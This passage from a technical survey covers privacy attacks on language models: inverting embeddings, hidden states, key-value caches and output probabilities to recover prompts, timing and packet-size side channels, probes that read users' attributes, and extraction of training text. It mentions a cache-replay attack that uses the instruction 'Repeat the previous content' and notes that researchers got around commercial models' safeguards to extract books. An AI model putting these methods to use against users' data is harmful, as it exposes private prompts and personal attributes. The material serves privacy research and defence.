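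Attackers can also reconstruct text from stolen vectors without access to the encoder during the attack. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a model that does this with only 78 million parameters. It reached 81.3% accuracy on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and 78.5% on Google's EmbeddingGemma, after training on 2 million text samples for each.

There is much less evidence on long passages. Popular encoders accept thousands of tokens, but Morris and colleagues tested only up to 128, and *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) notes that earlier inversion work had dealt only with short texts or natural images. Some indirect evidence comes from research on search. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) found that compressing a long document into one embedding makes details hard to find. Encoding documents in chunks raised the average retrieval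 score from 35 to 51 with one model and from 44 to 59 with another. If a search engine can't find a detail in the embedding, an attacker may struggle to extract it too, although a patient's name could be recoverable even when most of the wording is not.

Companies that chunk their documents to improve search may also make the text easier to recover from its embeddings, because each vector has less text to represent. The hidden states of a model that generates text give an attacker even more information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) points out that they include a separate vector for every token.

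## Recovering prompts from hidden states, caches and output probabilities

A running language model produces hidden states, keys and values for every token, and a probability for every possible next token. All of these depend on the prompt, so anyone who obtains them can try to recover the prompt from them.

### Why different prompts give different states

It was natural to assume that exact recovery was impossible, because some of a model's operations discard information. Normalisation, for example, gives almost the same result for a vector and for the same vector doubled. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the model as a whole still keeps prompts apart. Let r(s; θ) be the final-layer hidden state at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. With probability one,

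s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call such a function injective. The theorem has four conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chatbots, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Its vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite.
- Its components are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point. Smooth functions such as GELU, a common choice, qualify, but functions with a sharp corner do not.
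- Its initial weights are random draws from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with two different prompts and the squared distance between their final states:

h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

Since every component is analytic, h is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in the last token, the weights can pass that token's embedding straight through. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. Random initial weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one. Because there are only finitely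 many pairs of prompts, the weights also separate all of them at once with probability one.

Training has zero probability of moving the weights onto one of these curves and causing a collision. Each gradient step is also an analytic function of the weights, so it can stretch and bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into one without.

The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round them. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, enough to specify about 3,900 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. Prompts longer than this outnumber the possible states, so some must collide, meaning they share the same state. Most of these prompts would be gibberish, and a collision is unlikely to turn up by chance. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no collisions.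 They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding none. These tests matter because developers usually train large models with methods such as Adam rather than the plain gradient descent in the theorem.

### Rebuilding a prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the prompt from the hidden states at one layer. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that position, so once the attacker knows the first few tokens, they can try each candidate for the next one, run the model, and see which candidate reproduces the stolen state.

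A hypothetical model has a vocabulary of three words, "ferry", "late" and "again", and each of its hidden states consists of two numbers. An attacker has stolen the states (0.9, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.7), which the model produced while processing a two-word prompt.

| Position | Text the attacker tries | State the model computes | Stolen state | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | late | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.2) | No |
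| 1 | ferry | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2) | Yes |
| 2 | ferry ferry | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.7) | No |
| 2 | ferry again | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.7) | No |
| 2 | ferry late | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.7) | Yes |

The prompt was "ferry late". The attacker needed five checks, out of a maximum of six, three for each position. Trying whole prompts could have taken nine, one for each possible two-word prompt. The difference is small here but grows quickly with prompt length and vocabulary size. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, SipIt needs at most 20 × 50,000 checks, or one million, while trying whole prompts could take 50,000^20, or about 10^94.

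SipIt usually tries far fewer tokens than the maximum because it uses gradients to decide which to try first. On GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, it recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took over an hour for each.

### Is an injective model an insecure one?

An injective model exposes its prompts only to an attacker with enough access. SipIt requires the model's weights and the hidden state at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state alone to future work. Without the earlier states, the attacker can't confirm each token before moving on to the next.

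The stolen states may also be inexact because a system has rounded them or added noise. SipIt is still guaranteed to work if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. That distance can be small. Among the 100,000 test prompts, the closest pair of states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. The attack may still succeed with larger errors, since random noise doesn't necessarily push a state towards the wrong candidate.

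To test robustness, Nikolaou and colleagues quantised two models, storing their weights at a lower precision of 4 bits. SipIt recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from each, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. The test shows that low-precision models are vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about attackers whose copy differs from the victim's, or about noise deliberately added to the states, because an attacker who runs the same quantised model computes the same states as the victim.

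In their July 2026 study of GPT-2 Small, Słowikowski and Majewski ran SipIt on 100 ten-token prompts. It recovered all of them, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own method adjusts an artificial embedding until the model's output matches the stolen state, then looks for the nearest real token. This method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when it considered up to 2,000 nearby tokens, and 97.5% when it considered up to 10,000 and ran more optimisation steps. It was 27 to 47 times slower than SipIt.

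Most of the slower method's errors were on common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas, whose embeddings lie close together. It recovered names, technical terms and digits almost perfectly, so a failed reconstruction may still contain everything an attacker wants. The attacker can also locate errors without seeing the original prompt, because after a wrong token the model's states no longer match the stolen ones.

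Nikolaou and colleagues describe hidden states as "the prompt in disguise", which is a fair description for anyone who holds the model's weights and a full set of states. They argue that data-protection rules for prompts should also cover hidden states. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights are not personal data, but that opinion was about training data and did not address the states a model computes while in use.

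### Sending states to a server

Split inference runs some of a model's layers on the user's device and the rest on a server. The prompt stays on the device, but the server receives hidden states. Auditors may also read hidden states to check for false statements or misuse. According to *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025), researchers had traditionally believed that prompts could not be recovered from these states, especially those in deep layers, which they thought were too abstract to reveal the original words.

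Dong and colleagues' method attacks the whole prompt at once. It starts with blank input embeddings and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the model's states closer to the stolen ones, then replaces each embedding with the nearest token. This works for shallow layers, but the gradients become unmanageably large in deeper ones. For deeper layers, the method builds each embedding from about 4,000 basis vectors, which keeps the gradients stable. The table shows results for 479 short prompts on Llama-2, which has 32 layers.

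| Stolen states come from | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 52.6% | 88% |
| Layer 8 | 48.2% | 83% |
| Layer 16 | 31.7% | 69% |
| Layer 24 | 27.4% | 75% |
| Layer 32 | 4.0% | 56% |

The decline in recovery at deeper layers probably reflects the method more than any loss of information, since SipIt recovered every prompt from GPT-2's last layer. An attacker with the model's weights and a hidden state for every token can match tokens one at a time instead of solving for the whole prompt at once.

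Dong and colleagues reconstructed a 4,112-token medical query from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with a token F1 of 87%. On the 25 longest prompts from a mental-health dataset, the best settings averaged 98%. They recovered none of these long prompts exactly, but many errors were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". One reconstruction still described a pregnant woman's dispute with her ex-boyfriend over their daughter.

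*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) reported nearly perfect recovery of prompts from the hidden states of several open-weight models. Its attack also works token by token, but it scores the whole vocabulary before choosing each token. In *Cascade*, a post about the same research, Thomas and colleagues explain that the attack works because different prompts never seemed to produce the same states, a property that Nikolaou and colleagues later proved.

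These results are a problem for services that scramble hidden states instead of encrypting them. Computing on encrypted data takes a lot of computing power, so some private-inference schemes let the server see the states in shuffled order. According to *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), an earlier version of *Hidden No More*, the designers of these schemes rely on the enormous number of possible orders for security. But shuffling a vector doesn't change the values in it, so an attacker can sort the numbers in the stolen state, do the same for each candidate, and compare the two lists without finding the original order. The attack in *Hidden No More* still worked against several schemes based on shuffling or noise.

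Recovering prompts is harder for an attacker without the model's weights. Many models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so Dong and colleagues trained a public model to imitate the target's states and attacked the imitation. Using Llama-3 to attack a medical model derived from it, they reached a token F1 of only 43% on mental-health prompts.

A translation model trained to turn hidden states into text worked better. To train one, an attacker must be able to run their own texts through the target model and see the resulting states. After training on fewer than 10,000 general prompts, the translator recovered long mental-health prompts to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 with a token F1 of 91%. On coding prompts, which were less like its training data, its F1 was 60%.

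In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) studied systems that spread a model's layers across several participants' computers. Two of their attacks recovered prompts with more than 90% accuracy. Another, for an attacker with few queries and no additional data, typically exceeded 50%. A volunteer who lends a computer to such a network may therefore be able to read other people's prompts.

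### Attacking a key-value cache

Hidden states can be short-lived, but a system deliberately keeps the key-value cache. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) points out that services tend to store caches and move them between machines unencrypted, even if they encrypt users' messages, because a cache can take up many gigabytes and encrypting it would slow the service down. The cache may even sit outside the protected hardware that a "confidential" service uses for its computations. The study's adversary is the service's operator, who has the cache and the model's weights but can't watch the computation itself.

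The most direct attack uses algebra. Ignoring position information, the model computes each value vector v by multiplying a vector x, which represents the token, by a known matrix W. If W has an inverse, then

v = xW, so x = vW⁻¹

At the first layer, x comes straight from the token's embedding, so the attacker can look up the token. At deeper layers, x mixes in information from the surrounding context, and the method returned nonsense. It also fails on most newer models because they save memory by making keys and values shorter than x, which leaves the equation with many solutions. Llama-3.2-1B was an exception, with almost perfect recovery from the first layer.

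The *collision attack* avoids inverting anything. Like SipIt, it tries candidates for the next token and compares the results with the stolen data. To save time, it starts with the tokens that the model considers most likely and accepts the first one whose distance from the stolen entry is unusually small. If the right token is the r-th candidate, the chance of success is

P(success | r) = P(d_other > τ)^(r−1) × P(d_target < τ)

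where τ is the threshold for acceptance, d_other is the distance for a wrong token and d_target is the distance for the right one. Suppose the right token always passes and each wrong one has a 0.13% chance of passing. If the right token is 64th in line, the attack gets it right about 92% of the time. That sounds high, but a 20-token prompt made up of such tokens would survive intact less than 20% of the time, and one wrong token also spoils the context for everything after it.

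Luo, Shao and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 real chatbot conversations. With a standard threshold, ROUGE-L scores for models whose exact weights they had ranged from 36 to 84 out of 100. An attacker who can run known text through the system and see the resulting cache can set a better threshold, which raised the scores to between 98 and 100. The attack worked with the cache from any single layer.

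The attack is less reliable if the attacker's weights differ slightly from the target model's. When the attacker used a public model against a fine-tuned version of it, the best scores were 87 for the first layer's cache and 23 for the middle layer's. An attacker who has the whole cache can still use the first layer. Using the original LLaMA-7B to attack Llama-2-7B failed completely. The two models have similar designs, but their developers trained them separately, so their internal vectors don't correspond.

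An attacker can also load the stolen cache into a copy of the model and add the instruction "Repeat the previous content," so that the model treats the victim's conversation as its own context. This attack needs the cache from every layer and is much less exact, with an average ROUGE-L of 42, but it takes only one attempt. It can also work when the system has deleted parts of the cache to save memory. Such deletion breaks the exact matching the collision attack needs.

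Obfuscating the cache doesn't necessarily prevent recovery. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on obfuscated caches that identified all 359,936 tokens in one test. The attack also recovered every token of 602 prompts from a live copy of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. It identifies which tokens are in each block of the cache but not their order. A language model can then arrange them into likely sentences, which restores much of the meaning.

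### What output probabilities reveal

Many people who never see a model's internal states can see its probabilities, because some services return them with each reply. These are more revealing than they look. The model computes its logits by multiplying the final hidden state h by a matrix with one row, w_i, for each token i in the vocabulary. The log-probability of token i is

log p_i = w_i · h − c

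where c is the same for every token. Subtracting one log-probability from another removes c:

log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j) · h

Each difference gives one linear equation in the numbers that make up h. A model with 4,096-number states and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens produces 128,000 probabilities, but they all depend on the 4,096 numbers in h. An attacker who knows the matrix can usually solve for h with about 4,097 precise probabilities, so publishing the full list effectively gives that attacker the last hidden state.

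That state covers only the last position, so the attacker can't run SipIt. Logit2text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead trains a second model to turn a full list of next-token probabilities into the prompt. When Dong and colleagues tested it on their 479 short prompts, it recovered 25.4% exactly, with a token F1 of 75%. It did better than their own attack on the last layer's states, even though the target model computes the probabilities from those states. This is another sign that their low score for the last layer came from their attack method.

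Nazir and colleagues improved on logit2text in 2025. Their method uses the probabilities from several steps of the reply, so it effectively has several hidden states instead of one. It also compresses each step's list of probabilities to the size of a hidden state, which loses very little because the list has no more degrees of freedom than a hidden state. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, credit the method with substantial gains in exact recovery.

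Recovery rates depend heavily on the second model's training data. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested logit2text on eight sets of user prompts, with 15,000 training examples for each. It recovered only 0.05% of the prompts exactly. The original version was trained on about 2.3 million examples, and Dong and colleagues tested it on prompts from the same collection as those examples.

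### Working back from the reply alone

The injectivity theorem does not help an attacker who sees only the text of a reply, because different prompts can produce the same reply. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2". Longer replies reveal more because they tend to repeat words from the prompt and follow its structure. Still, recovering a whole prompt is harder than detecting a single secret in a reply, where the attacker can choose from a list of possible answers.

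Ye and colleagues' method, Inv2A, converts the reply into vectors and feeds these into the original model, which writes out the likely prompt. They reason that a model that has learned which replies follow from which prompts has already learned much of the reverse. The attacker needs the model's weights, but these are public for many models. On the eight sets of user prompts, Inv2A recovered 10.4% of the prompts exactly from a single reply, compared with 4.0% for the best earlier method trained for the task. Its average token F1 was 66%. Making the replies more random by raising the temperature offered little protection. In one comparison, raising it from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered exact recovery from 6.9% to 4.6%.

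System prompts, the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot, were much harder to recover word for word. Inv2A used the replies to eight questions and recovered only two of 500 prompts exactly (0.4%). But GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored the reconstructions 94 out of 100, presumably because they captured most of the meaning. A competitor who wants to copy a chatbot may not need the exact wording.

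Suhail and colleagues' method, PTP, needs only the target model's text outputs and its tokeniser. They train a new model to generate text backwards, predicting each token from the ones that come after it. Most of the training text comes from the target model, which generates a passage for each token in its vocabulary, starting with that token. They then fine-tune the backwards model on 400 real prompts with the target's replies. Given a new reply, the backwards model predicts the prompt that came before it, from the last token to the first.

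Suhail and colleagues report that PTP had an "exact match" score of 64.8 on 100 prompts for Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, compared with 25.4 for the best version of an earlier text-only method. The score probably counts matching tokens. It can't be the percentage of prompts recovered in full, because each full recovery has a token F1 of 100%, so the average token F1 would be at least 64.8, and they report 63.6. The score is therefore not comparable with Inv2A's 10.4%, and the target model was also much smaller.

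PTP did far worse on replies from Llama-2-7B, with an "exact match" score of 17 and a token F1 of 12, partly because the backwards model used a different tokeniser. Its reconstructions were still often close in meaning to the original prompts. It recovered a request for steps to advertise a named brand on Pinterest almost word for word, but added an invented question at the end. An employer who found only the chatbot's reply on a shared printer could learn a lot from such a reconstruction, but couldn't be sure which details the employee had typed.

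### Timing and packet sizes

Some attackers see neither the model's states nor its text but can measure how long it takes to respond. If two users' prompts begin with the same text, a service can save time by reusing the key-value cache for that text. *CachePrune* (2026) outlines the usual attack, in which the attacker guesses how another user's prompt begins and sends that text to the service. A faster response suggests that the service had already processed it.

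Luo, Shao and colleagues consider this impractical on modern systems, which typically reuse caches in blocks of 16 tokens. An attacker would have to guess a whole block, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^80 possible blocks. That is a good argument against blind guessing, but many prompts are partly predictable. Suppose a clinic's software puts every patient's details into the same form before sending it to a chatbot. If the attacker knows the form and everything in the block except the diagnosis, they only have to try a list of diagnoses.

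Keeping each user's cache separate would stop attackers from testing other users' prompts this way, but it is slower. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that separate caches increased the wait for the first token by 8% to 39% with Llama-2-70B when users' prompts overlapped. Timing attacks are also possible when a model runs at home. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes an attack in which another program on the same computer monitors which parts of the processor's own cache are in use. The program can then infer which rows of the embedding table the model has looked up, and therefore which tokens the model is processing. The program needs no special permissions to do this.

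The speed of a reply can also reveal how predictable it is. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Predictable text appears faster because the main model accepts more of the draft. Du and colleagues report that attackers can use these differences in speed to infer the topic of a private conversation.

Someone on the same Wi-Fi network can learn more if a chatbot sends each token in its own packet as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the letters but not necessarily the packet's size, which may reveal how many letters the token has. For example, if the reply is "You should see a kidney doctor" and each word is one token, an eavesdropper would see lengths of 3, 6, 3, 1, 6 and 6. Many other sentences fit that pattern, but most are nonsense or unlikely to come from a chatbot. Du and colleagues describe attacks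 that use the predictability of language to reconstruct text from such lengths, without access to the user's device. A longer reply gives the eavesdropper more context for choosing among the candidates, and chatbots often begin with stock phrases that are easy to recognise.

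## Reading personal attributes out of hidden states

An attacker who recovers a prompt gets the words the user typed, but hidden states can also encode the model's inferences about that user. If the user writes "The ferry was late, so I missed the start of dialysis", inversion recovers that sentence. The hidden states may also encode an inference that the user is elderly, which can affect the model's reply whether or not it is correct.

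An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written entirely in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that the model had been representing the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. They traced the habit to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Inverting those hidden states would have recovered an English message, but reading the model's guess about the user from them would have suggested, on very little evidence, that the user was Russian.

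### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and p is the estimated probability that the user has the attribute. To train the probe, someone collects hidden states from conversations with users they know to have or lack the attribute, then adjusts w until p is high for users with the attribute and low for the others.

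Suppose hidden states have only three numbers and a probe for being over 65 has the weights (1.5, 0.5, 1). If one user's state is (2, −1, 0.5), the weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, which the logistic function converts to a 95% probability that the user is over 65. Another user's state of (−1, 1, 0.5) gives a sum of −0.5 and a probability of 38%. Real states have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same and takes almost no compute.

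*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that stolen representations alone are not enough to train such an attack, because the attacker also needs to know the attribute for some of the records. An attacker who can run the same model can create such records by inventing users with known attributes and recording the states that their conversations produce.

### A chatbot's guesses about its user

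In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes this way on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 wrote 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of a given age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status.

They trained two kinds of probe. The "reading" probes used the state at the end of an added line, such as "I think the gender of this user is". The "control" probes used the state at the end of the user's last message. The table shows their accuracy at the best layer on conversations held back from training, along with the chatbot's accuracy when asked directly.

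| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probe | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probe | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Asking the chatbot | 48% | 10% | 60% | 41% |

Asking the chatbot about gender worked so badly because it declined to guess in 88% of conversations. The researchers traced one conversation layer by layer and found that the middle layers favoured the right answer but the last two overrode it. So a refusal doesn't show that the model hasn't inferred the attribute. The probes also needed little training data, since their accuracy roughly levelled off at 300 to 500 conversations per category.

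The imaginary users were probably easier to classify than real ones, because the models that wrote them had instructions to make the attribute show, and some of the users stated their age outright. Chen, Wu and colleagues also tried the gender probes on 3,044 real Reddit users, with five comments from each. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for men and women, was 85% for the reading probe and 70% for the control probe. The reading probe's added line prompts the model to work out the user's gender, so the control probe's lower figure is the one that shows what the model represents without that prompt.

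In another test, 19 volunteers asked the chatbot for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan while a dashboard showed the probes' readings. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women. Most of the volunteers were students or researchers, so these rates may not hold for other people.

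To test whether the model uses what a probe reads, the researchers changed the states and watched the replies. This is called steering:

h′ = h + N v

where v is the direction that a probe has learned for an attribute and N sets the strength of the push. They wrote 30 questions per attribute with answers that might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, steered towards opposite values, and GPT-4 had to work out which answer was which. GPT-4 would be right half the time by guessing. It was right 93% to 100% of the time with the control probes' directions, and 80% to 93% with the reading probes'.

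Some answers changed for the worse. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A volunteer who wanted a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives got an eight-day one after making the same change.

The same volunteer, a man who had not mentioned his gender, kept getting suggestions for dresses. The dashboard showed that the chatbot represented him as a woman. The probe had accurately read the model's incorrect representation of his gender, but an attacker who saw only the reading could not have known that it was incorrect.

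### Tools that describe hidden states in words

A probe answers a single question chosen in advance. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead fine-tuned a second language model, the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about hidden states, using training data that paired states with questions and answers. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to identify a model's beliefs about its user, such as that the user is paranoid. Their decoder did better than questioning the model directly, and it predicted how the model would behave after they edited its internal states.

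Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained general-purpose decoders, or oracles, on about a million examples. These included questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words before or after a sequence of hidden states. One test used versions of Google's Gemma 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume a user of a particular gender and deny knowing it. With one plain question, the oracle outperformed earlier interpretability tools that relied on hand-tuned procedures. But fine-tuning had put the user's gender in the weights, so this result is little evidence of how well an oracle reads gender from an ordinary conversation.

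These tools do lower the skill an attacker needs. Training an oracle for the open model Qwen3-8B took the equivalent of 10 hours on one high-end GPU, and Karvonen and colleagues have published their code and trained models. Someone who doesn't know how to design a probe can now type a question about a stolen hidden state instead.

Getting a reliable answer still takes some expertise. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles for Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of detecting sycophancy, the original oracle's answers were right only half the time. Yet when the researchers compared the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No", it ranked a true case above a false one 83% of the time. A novice who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the hidden states contained no information about sycophancy.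 Bauer and colleagues also gave oracles extra training on narrow tasks, but the resulting oracles never beat simple linear probes. An attacker who knows which attribute they want and can generate examples would probably do better with a probe.

The decoder must also suit the target model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained decoders to read the states of Llama 3. A decoder built from Llama 3 correctly named a country's currency 79% of the time, while one built from the similarly sized Ministral never did.

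The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced don't need a question at all. One copy of the model writes a description z of a hidden state, and a second copy tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the rebuilt state. The descriptions mention traits such as the user's gender or occupation when the context implies them, so an attacker could find out something they hadn't thought to look for. Training is expensive, though. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each state also needs a description of about 500 tokens, which makes it impractical to read every token of a long conversation. An attacker can skip the training cost for popular open models, because the researchers have released autoencoders for them.

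### How much these tools invent

Every tool of this kind produces false claims, but no study has measured how often these are about users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions contain false claims about the input at "a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat through training. The descriptions were more reliable on themes than on details. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. If the same pattern holds for users, "works in healthcare" would be more reliable than the name of a hospital. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

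Activation oracles have a similar weakness. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, their answers are often too vague to check, and they "confidently hallucinate when pushed to be specific". The best available figure comes from a game in which the oracle must name a secret word that a model has learned to hint at but never say. Bauer and colleagues found that their oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked for ten answers per case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, 19.4% of cases remained, and the oracle was right in 94.3% of those.

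An attacker could use the same filter. Nobody has shown that personal attributes behave like secret words, but if they did, an attacker who stole the hidden states from 1,000 conversations would get 194 answers, about 183 of them correct.

Li and colleagues investigated where a decoder's answers come from. They asked about facts such as an athlete's sport or a country's currency, and compared a decoder given Llama 3's states with an ordinary copy of Llama 3 given only the text. Both averaged 64%. With Ministral, the copy given the text scored 68% and the decoder 61%. They also reconstructed the text from the states and answered from the reconstruction, which worked about as well as the decoder on most of the questions. When a decoder had knowledge that the target model lacked, its answers often came from that knowledge.

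A decoder that merely reconstructs the input has failed as a tool for studying how a model works, but it may be good enough for an attacker, since it exposes a user's age whether it reads the age from the state or infers it from recovered words. The decoder's prior knowledge is a bigger problem for the attacker. If a state encodes only that the user is a nurse, the decoder might add that the user is a woman because most nurses are. Interpretability researchers can check such a claim against the original conversation, but an attacker who has only the states can't, unless they can also invert them.

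*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) tries to make answers easier to check by reducing each state to a short list of active concepts before it reaches the decoder. A probe avoids some of these problems because it can't write free text, though it can still learn a stereotype from its training data.

### From a readable attribute to a leak

If a probe can read the user's age from a model's hidden states, this shows that the model leaks the age only if three more premises hold: the probe did not infer the age itself, the model represents the age and uses it, and an adversary can access those states.

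A probe can predict an attribute that the model has not inferred, because the probe also learns during training. If a hidden state merely preserves the word "dialysis", the probe can learn that people who write it tend to be older. One control trains the same probe on arbitrary labels to measure how much it can learn without help from the model. Another trains a similar classifier on word counts from the conversation, or on the states of a model with random weights. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has inferred the attribute.

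Chen, Wu and colleagues argue that their probes weren't simply picking up the conversation's wording, because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. This is weak evidence, because the probes read the last token, whose vector contains no information about earlier words until attention adds it. Accuracy would therefore rise over the early layers even if the model only copied words forward.

Their steering results are better evidence that the model uses the attribute. Even so, pushing a state along a direction shows that the model *can* respond to it, not that it does so in normal conversation. The complementary test removes the direction instead:

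h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w

After this change, the probe's total is zero for every user, so it can no longer distinguish them. If the replies change too, the model was probably using that direction. If they don't, the model may not have used the attribute, or may also have encoded it elsewhere. The unrequested dresses and the Russian replies are useful here because they occurred without any steering. Qwen3-8B is another useful case, where probes could read a PIN's first digit and the PIN also affected the lists the model wrote.

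An attack can succeed even if both premises are false. A probe that infers someone's illness from traces of their words exposes that illness, even if the model never represented it. The premises matter for the separate accusation that a chatbot has classified its users and treats them accordingly.

The privacy risk depends more on how much the states reveal beyond what the attacker already has. A probe should be compared with guessing from population frequencies, as in other attribute inference, and also with inference from the text itself. An attacker who can read a conversation can ask a strong model to infer the user's attributes, and none of these experiments shows that a probe would reveal more.

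In most cases, the risk therefore depends on who has access to the states. A stranger who uses a chatbot through its website never sees them, and the company that runs it usually has the text as well. People are at risk when their states go to a party that isn't supposed to see their words, such as the server in split inference, a safety auditor or an outside host that receives scrambled states. In split inference, the server may receive only shallow states, but it computes the deeper ones, where probes tend to work best.

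Many of these adversaries could also recover the prompt, which would make a probe unnecessary. A probe is more useful to an adversary who holds only the last token's state, or states too noisy for exact recovery, because telling two groups of users apart takes far less information than reconstructing a sentence. Probing also takes much less computation than inversion, which would be a large project for a million conversations. Checking a million states for signs of pregnancy takes one multiplication and one addition for each number in each state.

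## What pretraining stores and lets others infer

A model's hidden states change with every prompt, but its weights are the same for every user and keep traces of the training text. Suppose a small-town newspaper reported that a named man sued his employer after a kidney transplant, and a developer included the article in a pretraining corpus. An outsider might get the model to recite the article, establish only that it was in the corpus, ask the model about the man by name, or learn something about him that no single document states but several together imply. Researchers have tested all four, and success at one is often poor evidence about the others.

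### Reciting a passage

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that outsiders could get language models to print passages from their training data. In the usual test, the model gets 50 tokens of a passage and must produce the next 50 exactly. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues extracted entire books almost word for word from the open model Llama 3.1 70B by giving it a short opening and letting it continue.

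Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried the same with four commercial models from 2025. They gave each model the first words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more if the continuation was close enough to the original. Their score counts only long stretches of near-verbatim text. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok complied without this. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% partly reflects its refusals and may badly understate how much of the book its weights store.

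A famous novel is easier to extract than a private letter, because copies and quotations of the novel appear all over the web, whereas the letter may appear once. Even for the eleven copyrighted books that Ahmed and colleagues tried, most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. The results show that weights can hold a whole book, but not how likely a model is to recite the article about the man with the transplant.

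Recitation doesn't prove that a passage was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers collected passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every training text that shared a run of words of a given length with those passages, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of the passages. Some of these had survived in the training data as fragments too short for the filter to catch, and others were predictable.

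### Testing for a document

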